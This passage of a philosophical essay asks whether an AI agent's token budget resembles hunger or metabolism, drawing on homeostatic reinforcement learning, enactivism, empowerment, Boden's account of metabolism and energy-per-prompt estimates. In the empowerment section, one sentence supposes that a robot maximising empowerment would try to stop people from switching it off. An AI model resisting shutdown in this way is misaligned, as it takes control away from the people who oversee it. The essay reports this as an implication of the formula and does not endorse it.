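Most theories of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, take the reward as given. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin tried to derive it from the needs of the body. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe an animal's internal state, H, by a list of quantities such as its glucose level and body temperature. Each quantity h has a set point h*, the level that the body defends. The animal's drive, D, is its overall distance from these set points:

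D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, and the numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

If one quantity has a set point of 10, and n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the distance from that set point. A meal raises the level by 3. For an animal at level 4, drive falls from 36 to 9, so the meal is worth 27. At level 7, the same meal is worth 9. At level 10, the meal would overshoot the set point, so it is worth −9.

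The first part of this pattern fits experiments in which rats that had gone without food for longer worked harder for the same amount of it before giving up. Keramati and Gutkin offer the negative value of overshooting as a prediction to be tested. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) later applied the theory to the brain's dopamine responses to salt, which vary with the animal's need for it.

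A functionalist can find support in the formula because it contains no terms for cells or membranes. Evidence also suggests that hunger and thirst work through signals that don't always match what the body gets. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will relieve thirst, and bases the reward on that estimate. They suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste produces a false estimate in the same way.

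However, the animals' thirst also depended on how much water they had received. They stopped drinking after a certain total, whichever route the water had taken, so the body's actual state eventually corrected the signal. When an operator enters a false figure for the remaining tokens, nothing corrects it unless the operator's program also checks it against the real supply.

### A stock to spend and a state to maintain

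The main objection to the functional view is that an agent uses up a budget to complete a task, whereas an organism has to maintain a set point. Hunger signals that the organism has departed from that set point. The agent with 10,000 tokens finishes its audit with 1,000 unused and has lost nothing, because no remaining subtask is small enough to use them. It would be equally well off if it finished with none, whereas an animal dies if it exhausts its energy reserves.

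The two cases also differ in why more of the resource eventually stops helping. Tokens beyond 12,000 are worthless because the operator's list of tasks has run out, and a longer list would make them useful again. Food stops being rewarding at level 10 because the body has reached its set point.

Timing also matters to an animal in a way that it doesn't to the agent. The audit earns 13 points whether the agent uses most of its tokens early or late. If an animal simply added up its rewards, timing wouldn't matter to it either. Gains and losses would cancel, and the total would depend only on where its drive started and finished. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would do as well as one that had stayed fed throughout. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward coincides with staying near the set point only if the animal discounts the future, giving less weight to later rewards.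 It then has a reason to correct a deficit now and put off the next one. The total it maximises depends on the whole course of its internal state, as one would expect if the aim is to stay alive.

Some needs, such as the need for a stable body temperature, don't involve a stock that can be saved up or used on something else. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals were defending their temperature against a disturbance they expected.

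An agent can also learn from overspending in a way that an organism often can't. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* notes that most of the training methods it considers let the remaining budget fall below zero, possibly with a penalty, so that the agent can learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal cannot learn by experience that a body temperature above 45°C is bad. In their simulations, learners that started well away from the set point drifted back towards it and never reached the most extreme states, because each step away brought a punishment before the deviation became large.

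Jordan Theriault and colleagues make a broader version of this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They think it is a mistake to start with a mental ability, such as memory, and treat resources as a constraint on how the brain carries it out. They argue that brains evolved to regulate the body's resources, and that animals remember and pay attention because these abilities help with that regulation. Lieder and Griffiths reply that regulating resources is an important brain function that their method could be applied to, but that it is often useful to study one part of a complex system at a time.

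For people, the disagreement is mainly about method, since everyone accepts that a person has a body to regulate. It matters more for software agents. If Theriault and colleagues are right about brains, a token budget reverses the relation between task and resource found in animals, which perform tasks, directly or indirectly, to keep themselves supplied.

The contrast between stock and state is not perfectly sharp. Animals store fat and use it later. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their rivers, use up their reserves on one journey, and die after spawning. In this they are much like an agent with a fixed budget and a single task. But a salmon must use part of its reserve to keep its blood chemistry within narrow limits, while the agent uses none of its tokens to regulate an internal state.

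Unspent tokens could have value if an operator let them carry over to the next task. The agent would then have a reason to save them, as in Lieder and Griffiths's account of opportunity cost. But their value would depend entirely on later tasks, so if no more tasks were coming, the agent would have no reason to save them.

### Adding a set point

A functionalist can reply that designers can add what is missing. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, h could be the number of tokens in an account, since nothing requires it to be a property of a body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) already uses rewards of this kind to train artificial agents to regulate the internal states of their simulated bodies.

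Suppose the auditing agent's operator lets it keep unspent tokens in a reserve with a set point of 10,000. The reserve now holds 4,000. Drive is the square of the reserve's distance from the set point, measured in thousands of tokens, so it is 36. The agent receives 9,000 tokens for the audit. If it covers both the login code and the dependencies, it earns 11 points and saves nothing. If it covers only the login code, it earns 6 points and saves 4,000 tokens, which raises the reserve to 8,000 and lowers drive to 4.

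Whether the agent should do the dependency check depends on how the designer weighs points against drive. If each point counts for 5 units of drive, the check's 5 points are worth 25, less than the 32 units of relief from skipping it, so the agent should skip it. If each point counts for 8 units, the check is worth 40, and the agent should do it. Had the reserve started at 8,000, saving another 4,000 would have left it as far above the set point as it had been below. Skipping the check would then bring no relief, and the agent should do it at either rate. The agent would now treat the same audit differently depending on its internal state, much as an animal treats the same meal differently when it is hungry.

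The revised argument answers the objection that a surplus is worthless and that a budget gives the agent nothing to maintain. But it concedes that the equivalent of need comes from a set point rather than from scarcity alone. The two are independent, since the animals that received ethanol had a set point without any shortage, while an ordinary task budget creates a shortage but gives the agent no set point. The original claim was that any binding cost would be enough. The revised claim is that a system must also regulate some condition for its own sake, which existing token budgets do not provide.

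The origin of the set point also needs explaining. Keramati and Gutkin treat it as a product of evolution. A species that defended a body temperature of 60°C would leave no descendants, so an animal's set points are tied to what its body can survive. By contrast, the operator could set the agent's reserve at 10,000 tokens or at ten million without being wrong about what the agent requires. Russell and Subramanian likewise describe the utility function in their theory as "external to the agent" and as defining the designer's problem. An animal did not choose its set points either, but it dies if it strays too far from them.

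The formula also applies to a thermostat. If its set point is 20°C, its drive is the difference between 20°C and the room temperature. Few people would say that a thermostat needs warmth, so a functionalist who agrees has to require something more, such as that the system learn, anticipate disturbances and weigh several drives against one another, as animals do. A software agent might meet all these conditions, and its regulation would then be far more sophisticated than a thermostat's, but its reserve could still fall to zero without damaging anything that its activity maintains. A designer who wanted the shortfall to cause such damage would have to connect the reserve to the agent's survival, as some experimenters do in simulated economies where agents must earn the resources they run on.

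## The case that a software process could be precarious in its own right

A designer can make an agent defend a reserve of tokens, but that doesn't settle whether a program could ever be at risk in the way a cell is. Some philosophers think enactivism leaves room for that possibility. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that even a very simple computer can pass the tests enactivists use to judge the nervous system autonomous. They claim only that being a computer does not prevent a system from being autonomous, and they don't defend enactivism or the view that minds are computers.

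Enactivists have objected to computational theories of mind partly because those theories treat computation as operating on representations, states that stand for things in the world. Villalobos and Dewhurst avoid this objection by adopting a mechanistic account, on which a machine computes by operating on discrete states, whether or not they stand for anything. That leaves the objection that computers are controlled from outside.

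### Closing the loop

Evan Thompson contrasts a living cell with an automatic bank machine. The machine receives instructions, processes them and delivers a result, whereas the cell determines for itself how it reacts to its surroundings. Villalobos and Dewhurst reply that whether a system has inputs and outputs can depend on how someone has connected it.

Their example is a thermostat with a sensor wired to a radiator. If the sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, a cold day in the first house warms the second, but nothing that happens in the second affects the sensor. This system has an input and an output. If both parts are in the same house, the radiator warms the air and the air affects the sensor. The air now connects the radiator back to the sensor, just as the wire connects the sensor to the radiator, so the observer chooses which point in the loop to call the input.

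Villalobos and Dewhurst then apply this to a Turing machine, the simple device with which Alan Turing defined computation in 1936. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and fixed rules that determine what the head writes and where it moves. They follow A. J. Wells in treating the tape as part of the machine's surroundings, whereas textbooks usually treat it as the machine's memory. Wells went back to Turing's original model, a person doing sums on paper, in which the person corresponds to the head and rules, and the paper to the tape. The loop between machine and tape is closed because what the machine writes affects what it later reads, which in turn determines what it writes next. If the machine read one tape and wrote on another, the loop would be open, because it would never read what it had written.

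An agent passes this test without difficulty. It edits a file, runs the tests, and reads results that depend on its edit.

Villalobos and Dewhurst also consider self-determination, which they trace to Humberto Maturana's idea of structural determinism. An outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's structure determines what that change is. A light touch affects a phone but not a marble table. Similarly, one Turing machine may respond to a 0 by replacing it with a 1 and moving up the tape, while another leaves the 0 alone and moves down.

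These conditions exclude very little. Maturana thought that every physical system was structurally determined, including a marble table or a bank machine. The closed loop is also a weaker condition than the closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, which requires that each process would stop without the others. A radiator, for example, can stay on after its sensor breaks. Villalobos and Dewhurst do show that enactivists cannot dismiss computers just because they have inputs and outputs, but whether computers qualify then depends on whether they are precarious.

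### A machine that looks for its own fuel

Engineers normally keep a computer's power supply independent of its answers, so a wrong calculation doesn't turn off the electricity. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that this is for the users' convenience and isn't part of what makes something a computer. They imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and uses its computations to find more, so it can keep computing only if its computations secure that energy. They suggest such a machine would have "at least some degree" of precarious autonomy, "or something close to that".

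This machine burns fuel and replenishes it through a search that its computations direct. If the search fails, the computations stop. But the head, the motor and the rules remain unchanged, so someone could refuel the machine a month later and restart it at the same square of the tape. It therefore resembles Nave's electricity control centre, whose activity depends on its own success but whose structure survives a blackout.

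Villalobos and Dewhurst also say that engineers could make a Turing machine as robust or as fragile as they liked, which allows a stronger example. Suppose the head wore away within days, and the machine's computations had to direct the head's repair as well as the search for fuel. After a long stop, the head would have worn away, and no amount of fuel would restart the machine. If the machine also repaired its repair tools, it would come close to the closure that Nave requires. Villalobos and Dewhurst do not develop this version. They admit that imagining a precarious computer doesn't prove that one could be precarious in the full enactive sense, since they have not shown that it would have norms, purposes or an individual identity of its own.

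Decay and repair alone do not make a software process precarious. The main memory of an ordinary server stores data as electrical charges that leak, and a control circuit has to rewrite them many times a second. But the circuit does this whatever the program computes, so a language model's memory would be refreshed just as reliably if all its answers were wrong.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, hold that computation is a mathematical description, and that a physical machine which fits the description is not itself computational in nature. On that view, the foraging machine might be precarious, but its program would not be. Villalobos and Dewhurst can accept much of this, since their claim is about physically built machines. It is a bigger problem for anyone who claims that a software agent is precarious, because the agent's program and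 trained model can move to another server without losing anything.

Some recent work treats precariousness as something to engineer. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) makes it one of three conditions for an artificial speaker, along with having a body and taking part in conversation. It counts agents that regulate internal variables as precarious, a looser standard than Di Paolo and Thompson's, but it excludes persistent personal assistants. *OpenLife* (2026) describes lifelike autonomy as a matter of degree, yet it classes today's coding agents as sophisticated automation because their norms do not come from the conditions of their own persistence. So even people who expect artificial autonomy don't think a long-running agent has it yet.

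### Habits that depend on repetition

The foraging machine imitates metabolism, but some enactivists think an artificial agent could instead become autonomous through its habits. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain that engineers have found it hard to build robots that physically produce themselves. Di Paolo first proposed the alternative of building robots whose patterns of sensing and moving are self-sustaining. Xabier Barandiaran developed this into a theory of sensorimotor autonomy in 2017, arguing that enactivists who consider only material self-production overlook other levels at which a system can be autonomous.

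On this view, a habit sustains itself because each repetition makes the next more likely, and it fades without exercise. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes habits as a source of norms that do not come from metabolism, because a person's established ways of acting make some actions fit and others feel wrong. These norms can conflict with metabolic ones, as when a smoker's evening cigarette preserves the habit but harms the body.

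*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) uses a computational model to present habits as patterns that share properties with self-maintaining biological processes and exist alongside other habits. As a simplified illustration, suppose a robot's tendency to turn left at a wall has a strength of 10, which falls by 1 every minute and rises by 2 each time the robot makes the turn. If turning left keeps the robot near the walls, so that it meets one every minute, the tendency gains 1 a minute. The behaviour then helps to sustain itself by bringing about the situations in which the robot repeats it. If someone instead moves the robot to an open field, the tendency disappears in ten minutes.

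*Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* describes a robot controller based on this idea and calls a habit "precarious but self-maintaining". But Di Paolo and Thompson's objection to programmed decay applies to the simplified robot. Its tendency weakens because a program subtracts 1, and that program isn't at risk. A person's habit depends on a nervous system that needs constant upkeep.

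Someone who defends artificial habits can answer that the argument concerns the pattern of behaviour, which would disappear if it were not exercised, even if the computer running it lasted for centuries. This is a fair reply if enactivists mean that habits can ground norms without metabolism. But the robot's norms would then concern only the survival of its habits. Turning left would be "good" in the sense that it preserves the tendency to turn left, and it is hard to see why that should matter to the robot.

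### Autonomous agents that are not alive

Even if the computer never becomes a living thing, it might still belong to an autonomous system. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, observes that Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by three conditions of agency, none of which refers to life. She argues that some systems that are not alive as wholes can meet these conditions.

One of Tomczyk's examples is a person who uses a smartphone or a computer program to solve a problem. Each influences what the other does next, so closely that she thinks it reasonable to treat the two as one system with its own boundary and aim. She also discusses groups, such as people in a queue, who develop a norm about who goes next. The norm affects how each of them behaves, although nobody outside the queue imposed it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and treated communications, rather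 than people, as the components of a social system, with each communication giving rise to others.

Luhmann's version would suit software agents best, since an agent's transcript is also a series of messages in which each one prompts the next. But John Mingers objected that Luhmann never adequately explained how communications arise from the people who take part. Tomczyk similarly acknowledges that all her own cases have living components, which are directly responsible for the system's norms and for making the system the source of its own activity. In a system made up of a person and a phone, for example, nothing on the phone acts to restart the system once the person puts it down.

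Her argument therefore gives more support to the claim that an autonomous agent need not itself be alive than to the claim that it could do without living parts. She does not rule out entirely artificial agents, but leaves them for separate treatment. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts that a language model can keep up the structure of a dialogue with a person and that the exchange may expand or shrink the person's autonomy, but holds that the model has no autonomy for the exchange to affect.

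### A pattern in the context window

If habits can be precarious, a pattern in an agent's transcript might be too. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so something an agent does a few times can become its usual practice for the rest of the task. However, many of these practices would return even if they were deleted from the transcript. An agent that runs the tests after every edit probably learned to do so in training, and would start again without the earlier examples. By Di Paolo and Thompson's test, that practice isn't precarious, because outside support keeps it going.

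A better candidate is something the agent made up during the task. Suppose it starts calling a troublesome group of files "the attic" and keeps a list of problems under that name. The agent returns to the attic because of the list, and adds an item to the list on each visit. If either the list or the visits ended, the other would soon end too. Nothing in the model's training or the operator's instructions would lead the agent to choose the same name again.

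Compaction can also make this pattern fade. The summary will probably mention the name and the list if the agent has been using them throughout its recent work, but it may omit them if the agent last used them a hundred turns ago. They will then be gone from everything the model reads. The pattern therefore survives by being used, as a habit does, and the finite context window puts it at risk.

The comparison fails when the agent stops working. A cell begins to deteriorate when its activity stops, but if the operator closes the agent's session, the text stays in storage, and the agent can resume with the same name and list a year later. Only further work can push the pattern out of the context window. While the agent is idle, the pattern depends on a disk that the operator or provider maintains.

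It is also unclear whose precariousness this would be. The agent might continue its task perfectly well after the pattern disappeared, so at most the pattern, not the agent, has a stake in the pattern's survival. Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity would require the pattern to detect that a summary is coming and act to prevent its own loss, but nothing in the pattern does either. The model might save the name in a notes file, but it would do this to help with the task. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that a model depends on external signals to judge its output, and no such signal marks the loss of the attic, because a summary without the name doesn't show that anything is missing.

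A token budget does not help maintain this pattern. Each use of the name consumes tokens, but running out of them only stops the work, and the pattern is not at risk while the work is stopped.

### Keeping options open

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, approach the problem from the side of values. Froese and Ziemke had objected that designers of robots supply the standard by which a robot's actions count as good or bad. Guckelsberger and Salge propose a standard that depends only on the relation between an agent's actions and what it can perceive of their effects. They call on an existing measure, empowerment:

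empowerment in state s = max I(S′; A), over every way of choosing among the available actions

A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. If a given action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. An agent that can produce four distinguishable results then has an empowerment of 2 bits. If all of its actions lead to the same result, its empowerment is 0 bits, however many actions it has.

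The earlier audit, with subtasks of 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 tokens, shows how a token limit would affect this measure. Suppose the agent can do any combination of subtasks that fits within the limit, including none, and can see afterwards which ones it has completed.

| Tokens left | Combinations it can afford | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4,000 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 8,000 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
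| 12,000 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 20,000 | 8 | 3 bits |

Unspent tokens now have a value that doesn't depend on how many points the operator awards for each subtask. But an agent that cared only about empowerment would never start the audit, because every completed subtask leaves it with fewer tokens and fewer things to do. Guckelsberger and Salge present keeping options open as what living things do when they have no more specific goal, so an operator who wanted the audit done would have to give the agent one.

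Guckelsberger and Salge link empowerment to survival because a precarious agent has to obtain energy and materials, which requires it to act on the world and perceive the effects. If its empowerment falls to zero, they argue, it can no longer do this, and its organisation will decay unless somebody rescues it. Keeping empowerment above zero therefore preserves the ability to keep it above zero. They compare this circle to autopoiesis and conclude that an agent which maintains it achieves organisational closure, but they concede that they have assumed a boundary between the agent and its world without showing that the agent produces one.

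An agent can also use the measure to detect danger before any damage occurs. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent near the edge is more likely to be blown off and lose all its options, so its empowerment is greater in the middle. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived when energy was scarce, without any explicit instruction to avoid death. A robot that sought to maintain its empowerment would also try to stop people from switching it off, since it can do nothing while off, even with a full battery.

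Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, because the agent cannot recover by itself. This definition is wrong because an agent can have zero empowerment without dying. Someone under heavy sedation can neither act nor perceive for several hours, but her cells keep repairing themselves and she wakes when the drug wears off. The agent with 2,000 tokens also has no options left in the audit, but nothing about it is decaying.

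They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious and can only help to maintain an existence that is already precarious for some other reason. They also note that most robots don't have to repair themselves continually, so switching one off does little harm for a long time. An enactivist can therefore accept empowerment as a useful guide for a system that is already precarious and still deny that the formula makes it so. Designers who install the formula in an ordinary software agent have still chosen a standard for it, though a more general one than a list of tasks.

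### Programs that die with their hardware

An ordinary program can outlast any machine that runs it, because engineers can copy it to another machine and get the same behaviour. In mortal computation, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, engineers would give up this advantage to save energy and make hardware more cheaply. Each device would learn to use the peculiarities of its own analogue circuits. The values it learned would be useless to a device with different circuits, and would be lost when the hardware failed. A device could pass on its knowledge only by teaching, as when a second device learns to imitate its answers.

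In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston develop the idea into a framework for building systems modelled on living things. They draw on thermodynamics, enactivism and the philosophy of life and death, and express the framework in terms of the free energy principle. According to this principle, organisms minimise a quantity from information theory called free energy, and so stay within the limited range of states in which they can exist.

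Kiverstein and colleagues point out that the principle can also be applied to a swinging pendulum or a Watt governor, the device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, so it does not by itself pick out organisms. They distinguish systems that merely fit the principle from those that select actions according to the future states they expect, and they think the second kind may offer a way to model sensorimotor autonomy. Other enactivists are less hopeful, arguing that organisms go through open-ended changes, such as metamorphosis, whereas a system that returns to a steady state loses its history.

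A simpler enactivist reply to mortal computation is that being mortal is different from being precarious. A porcelain vase is mortal, since nobody can restore the original once it is dust, but it stays in one piece without doing anything. A chip with learned values that engineers cannot copy might likewise sit in a drawer for years and still work when they next turned it on. What it had learned would be irreplaceable, but would have survived without any activity by the chip.

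Some mortal hardware could come closer. In certain analogue memory devices, the stored values drift over time. A machine built from them might have to keep practising its task to correct the drift, and if it stopped for long enough, it would permanently lose what it had learned. Unlike the fuel in Villalobos and Dewhurst's example, the learned values are part of the structure that performs the task, so the machine's ability would depend on its activity roughly as Nave demands. The machine would still fall well short of a cell, because it would rely on engineers to repair its circuits.

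Such a machine would also be a poor basis for the software agents that companies now sell. A provider can serve thousands of customers because it can run identical copies of a model on many servers, replace a broken server, and resume a task on a different one. With mortal hardware, it would have to train every device separately and would lose a device's particular skills when that device failed.

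## Whether a token budget is an energy budget

Commercial software agents can move between servers, but every server needs electricity, which gives the comparison with metabolism a physical basis. Each token a model reads or writes takes computation, and computation takes energy, so an operator who allots 100,000 tokens also seems to be allotting energy. Whether the budget resembles a metabolism depends on what a system must do with energy to metabolise.

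### Boden's three senses of metabolism

The philosopher Margaret Boden took up this problem for artificial life, the study of living processes by imitating them, often in software. Some researchers in the field defend "strong" artificial life, the view that a creature that exists only in a computer could literally be alive. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) argued that whether this view is right depends on which of three things we mean by metabolism.

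In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and keep existing. Creatures inside a computer meet this definition, because unplugging the machine destroys them. Boden's examples include Tierra, in which the biologist Thomas Ray let short self-copying programs compete for room in a computer's memory. But a volcano also depends on enormous amounts of energy, and Boden points out that it doesn't collect, store or budget that energy except in a loosely metaphorical sense.

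In the second sense, each creature also has its own finite packet of energy, which it uses up by acting, and it dies when the energy runs out and it cannot get more. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two robots that came close to this, Elmer and Elsie. These mechanical "tortoises" moved around the floor on battery power and from time to time stopped what they were doing to recharge. Boden accepts that such robots could count as alive if metabolism were meant only in this second sense.

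Many programs imitate the same arrangement. A simulated animal gains energy by eating and loses it by fighting or mating. Some programs give each drive its own energy packet, so an animal may have energy to mate but none to fight. Boden denies that these programs metabolise even in the second sense, because their packets are only numbers and the electricity that runs the programs comes from a plug or a battery.

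Biologists use a stronger sense, Boden's third, in which an organism budgets energy to build and maintain its body as well as to power its behaviour. A living cell does this constantly. It also benefits from storing energy, since a cell that could only use energy as it arrived would be as vulnerable as a computer in a power cut. Storage creates more work, because the cell has to convert its surplus into a form that keeps, break that down later, and deal with the waste.

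Boden tested this sense against Creatures, a 1990s computer game in which players raise small animals called norns. A norn has a brain of 1,000 artificial neurons and a body chemistry of 255 substances that combine, decay and speed up one another's reactions. The chemistry includes a model of glucose metabolism and affects how the norn behaves. The game's main designer regarded norns as primitive forms of life, and some players mourned them when they died.

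Boden agrees that norns really learn, since their behaviour changes with their individual history, but denies that they really metabolise, because the game contains no actual glucose. These claims can both be true, because learning is a change in how a system responds, which a program can undergo, whereas metabolism in the third sense is a process that matter and energy undergo. By the same reasoning, an agent could really economise on tokens without metabolising.

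She also writes that a system does not achieve metabolism by "assigning notional 'parcels' of computer power to distinct functions within the program". This is very close to a task budget, in which an operator might reserve 20,000 tokens for searching and 80,000 for reasoning.

Boden was defining life rather than mind. She rejects Maturana and Varela's view that all living things are cognitive systems, so she could allow that a program thinks even though it doesn't metabolise. Her claim that parcels of computer power are not metabolism is useful here because she isn't defending an enactivist theory of mind.

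### Processor time in Tierra

Several years earlier, Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, had described organic life as using energy to organise matter, and digital life as using processor time to organise memory. He treats processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space. In the abstract of *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he pairs memory with material instead, which suggests that he meant the comparison as a guiding metaphor and not a strict equivalence.

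Tierra's first creature was a program of 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of the same size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The processor executes 813 instructions to make each copy after the first. Creatures take turns on the processor, each getting a small slice of time. If a slice covered 80 instructions, one of these copies would take eleven turns.

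Creatures compete for processor time and can steal it. Parasites appeared early in Ray's runs. A typical one had only 45 instructions and no copying code, so it ran a neighbour's. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code keeps control and changes the parasite's settings so that the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. Ray describes this as subverting the parasite's energy metabolism, and the comparison fits because one creature gains a resource that the other loses.

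The analogy fits less well with how the creatures die. Ray included a "reaper" that starts killing creatures when the memory is about 80% full. It usually kills the oldest first, although creatures that make many errors move up its queue. No creature dies for lack of processor time or weakens while waiting for its next slice. If Ray had halved every slice, each copy would have taken about twice as many turns, but the creatures would have survived the wait.

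A bacterium in that position might starve. Suppose it takes in 10 units of food an hour, uses 6 to maintain itself and has 4 left for growth. If its intake falls to 5, it can't cover its maintenance and has to draw on its reserves, rather than simply growing at half the speed. Processor time in Tierra therefore resembles the energy a cell spends on growth and reproduction, but not the energy it spends on staying alive.

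An agent's rate limit works much like Ray's slices. If a provider halves the limit, a busy agent slows down. But the agent doesn't have to use any of its allowance to stay intact, so the allowance never becomes too small to keep it going.

### Where a cloud-hosted agent falls on the scale

Boden's first sense, the lowest step on the scale, requires that a thing's existence, and not just its activity, depend on energy. A creature that exists only in a computer's working memory meets this requirement. An agent that runs in a provider's data centre needs electricity to do anything, but its trained model and transcript stay on disk through a power cut, so it meets the requirement only if we identify the agent with its running computation.

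The agent does not fit the second sense because it has no battery. The servers draw power for many customers at once, and the provider reserves none of it for a particular agent. The agent that finished its security audit with 81,000 tokens left had no matching store of electricity. Those tokens were permission to use more of the provider's computers, which would have drawn the power only when the model ran.

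An agent on a laptop comes closer, since the battery is a real store of energy and the agent's work drains it. If someone put the agent in a robot that could find its own charging point, the robot would meet the second sense to the same extent as Grey Walter's tortoises did. But the packet of energy would be the battery's charge, not the token budget. The operator could allot more tokens than the battery could power, or stop the agent at its token limit while the battery still had charge. If the operator moved the agent back to the cloud, it would lose its packet of energy but keep the same token budget.

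Cloud agents are furthest from the third sense, since neither the audit's tokens nor the electricity used to process them built or repaired the agent. Boden holds that even mobile robots don't meet it, because they use real energy to move but don't produce or maintain their own bodies.

Boden's discussion of artificial limbs suggests an answer to the objection that the agent's body is the whole data centre, which may have backup batteries and has staff to replace broken parts. She doesn't count a pacemaker or a wooden leg as a living part of the body, even if it is vital to how someone lives, because the person's metabolism didn't make it and doesn't maintain it. An agent's relation to its data centre is weaker still, because the agent has no metabolising body to which the data centre could be attached and consists entirely of things that people make and maintain.

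### From tokens to joules

A token budget might measure energy even if the agent does not metabolise. To check this, we need to know how much electricity a model uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives Google's own figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, still relied on this figure in October 2026, along with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours.

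A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so Google's median prompt used 864 joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

864 joules ÷ 20 joules per second ≈ 43 seconds

The result depends on what we count. The specialised chips that run the model account for 58% of Google's figure, and the processors and memory that support them for another 25%. Google's total drops to 0.10 watt-hours under a narrower method, closer to that of earlier estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, but includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The brain's figure also depends on what we count, since a brain needs a body that uses several times as much energy.

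None of these figures describes an agent, which may call its model many times to carry out one instruction. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes a session with a coding agent as hundreds of queries that are longer than the median. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used his own agent's history to calculate that its median prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query (Fast Company Middle East). That would be about 150 watt-hours, although the article gives the unit as "kilowatt-hour", which doesn't fit the ratio.

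| Estimate | Electricity | Time it would run a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini prompt, narrower method | 0.10 Wh | 18 seconds |
| Gemini prompt, Google's full method | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query, Altman | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds |
| Free chatbot reply, Epoch AI | 0.6 Wh | 108 seconds |
| Median agent prompt, Hausfather | About 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |

The table compares amounts of energy but not what the energy is for. A brain's consumption changes little between rest and hard thought, because most of it supports activity that continues whatever the person is doing, such as keeping nerve cells ready to fire. Most of the energy a brain uses in 43 seconds therefore goes to upkeep. The model's 864 joules went into producing an answer and running the equipment, and the model was in the same condition afterwards as before.

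We also can't convert a token count into joules at a fixed rate. A model usually needs more energy to write a token than to read one, because it has to write tokens one after another but can process many input tokens together. Couch therefore estimates separate figures for input, output and input that the server has already cached. Anthropic's countdown counts every token equally, so a 1,000-token tool result and a 1,000-token report reduce the budget by the same amount, although writing the report probably takes much more electricity.

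Energy use also depends on the machine. Adolf argues that running a model on a home computer usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre. Different models also divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a token isn't a fixed unit of text.

People outside the company cannot measure energy per token for most commercial models. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates it by testing open models on known hardware and matching each closed model to the most similar ones. *AI and Energy*, a personal blog, reports that Couch's estimates for Claude rest partly on the ratios between Anthropic's prices for different types of token, and that the true figures could be three times higher or lower. Estimates based on price ratios cannot be evidence that a token's price tracks its energy use, because they assume that relative prices reflect relative energy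 use.

Energy per prompt also changes quickly. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* says that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 over 12 months. If that period ended with the 0.24 watt-hours of May 2025, the median a year earlier was about 8 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 24 minutes. Google is reporting its own progress, and the figure is per prompt rather than per token, so part of the fall could come from changes in what people asked or how much the model wrote. Even so, a budget of a hundred prompts would have used far more energy at the start of that year than at the end.

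### What changes when the price halves

Money is one step further from energy than tokens are. An operator who gives an agent a fixed sum determines how much electricity it can use only through two rates, neither of which the agent affects:

tokens = money ÷ price per token

energy = tokens × energy per token

For example, an operator gives an agent $10. Tokens cost $5 per million, and the provider's servers use 400 watt-hours to process each million. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

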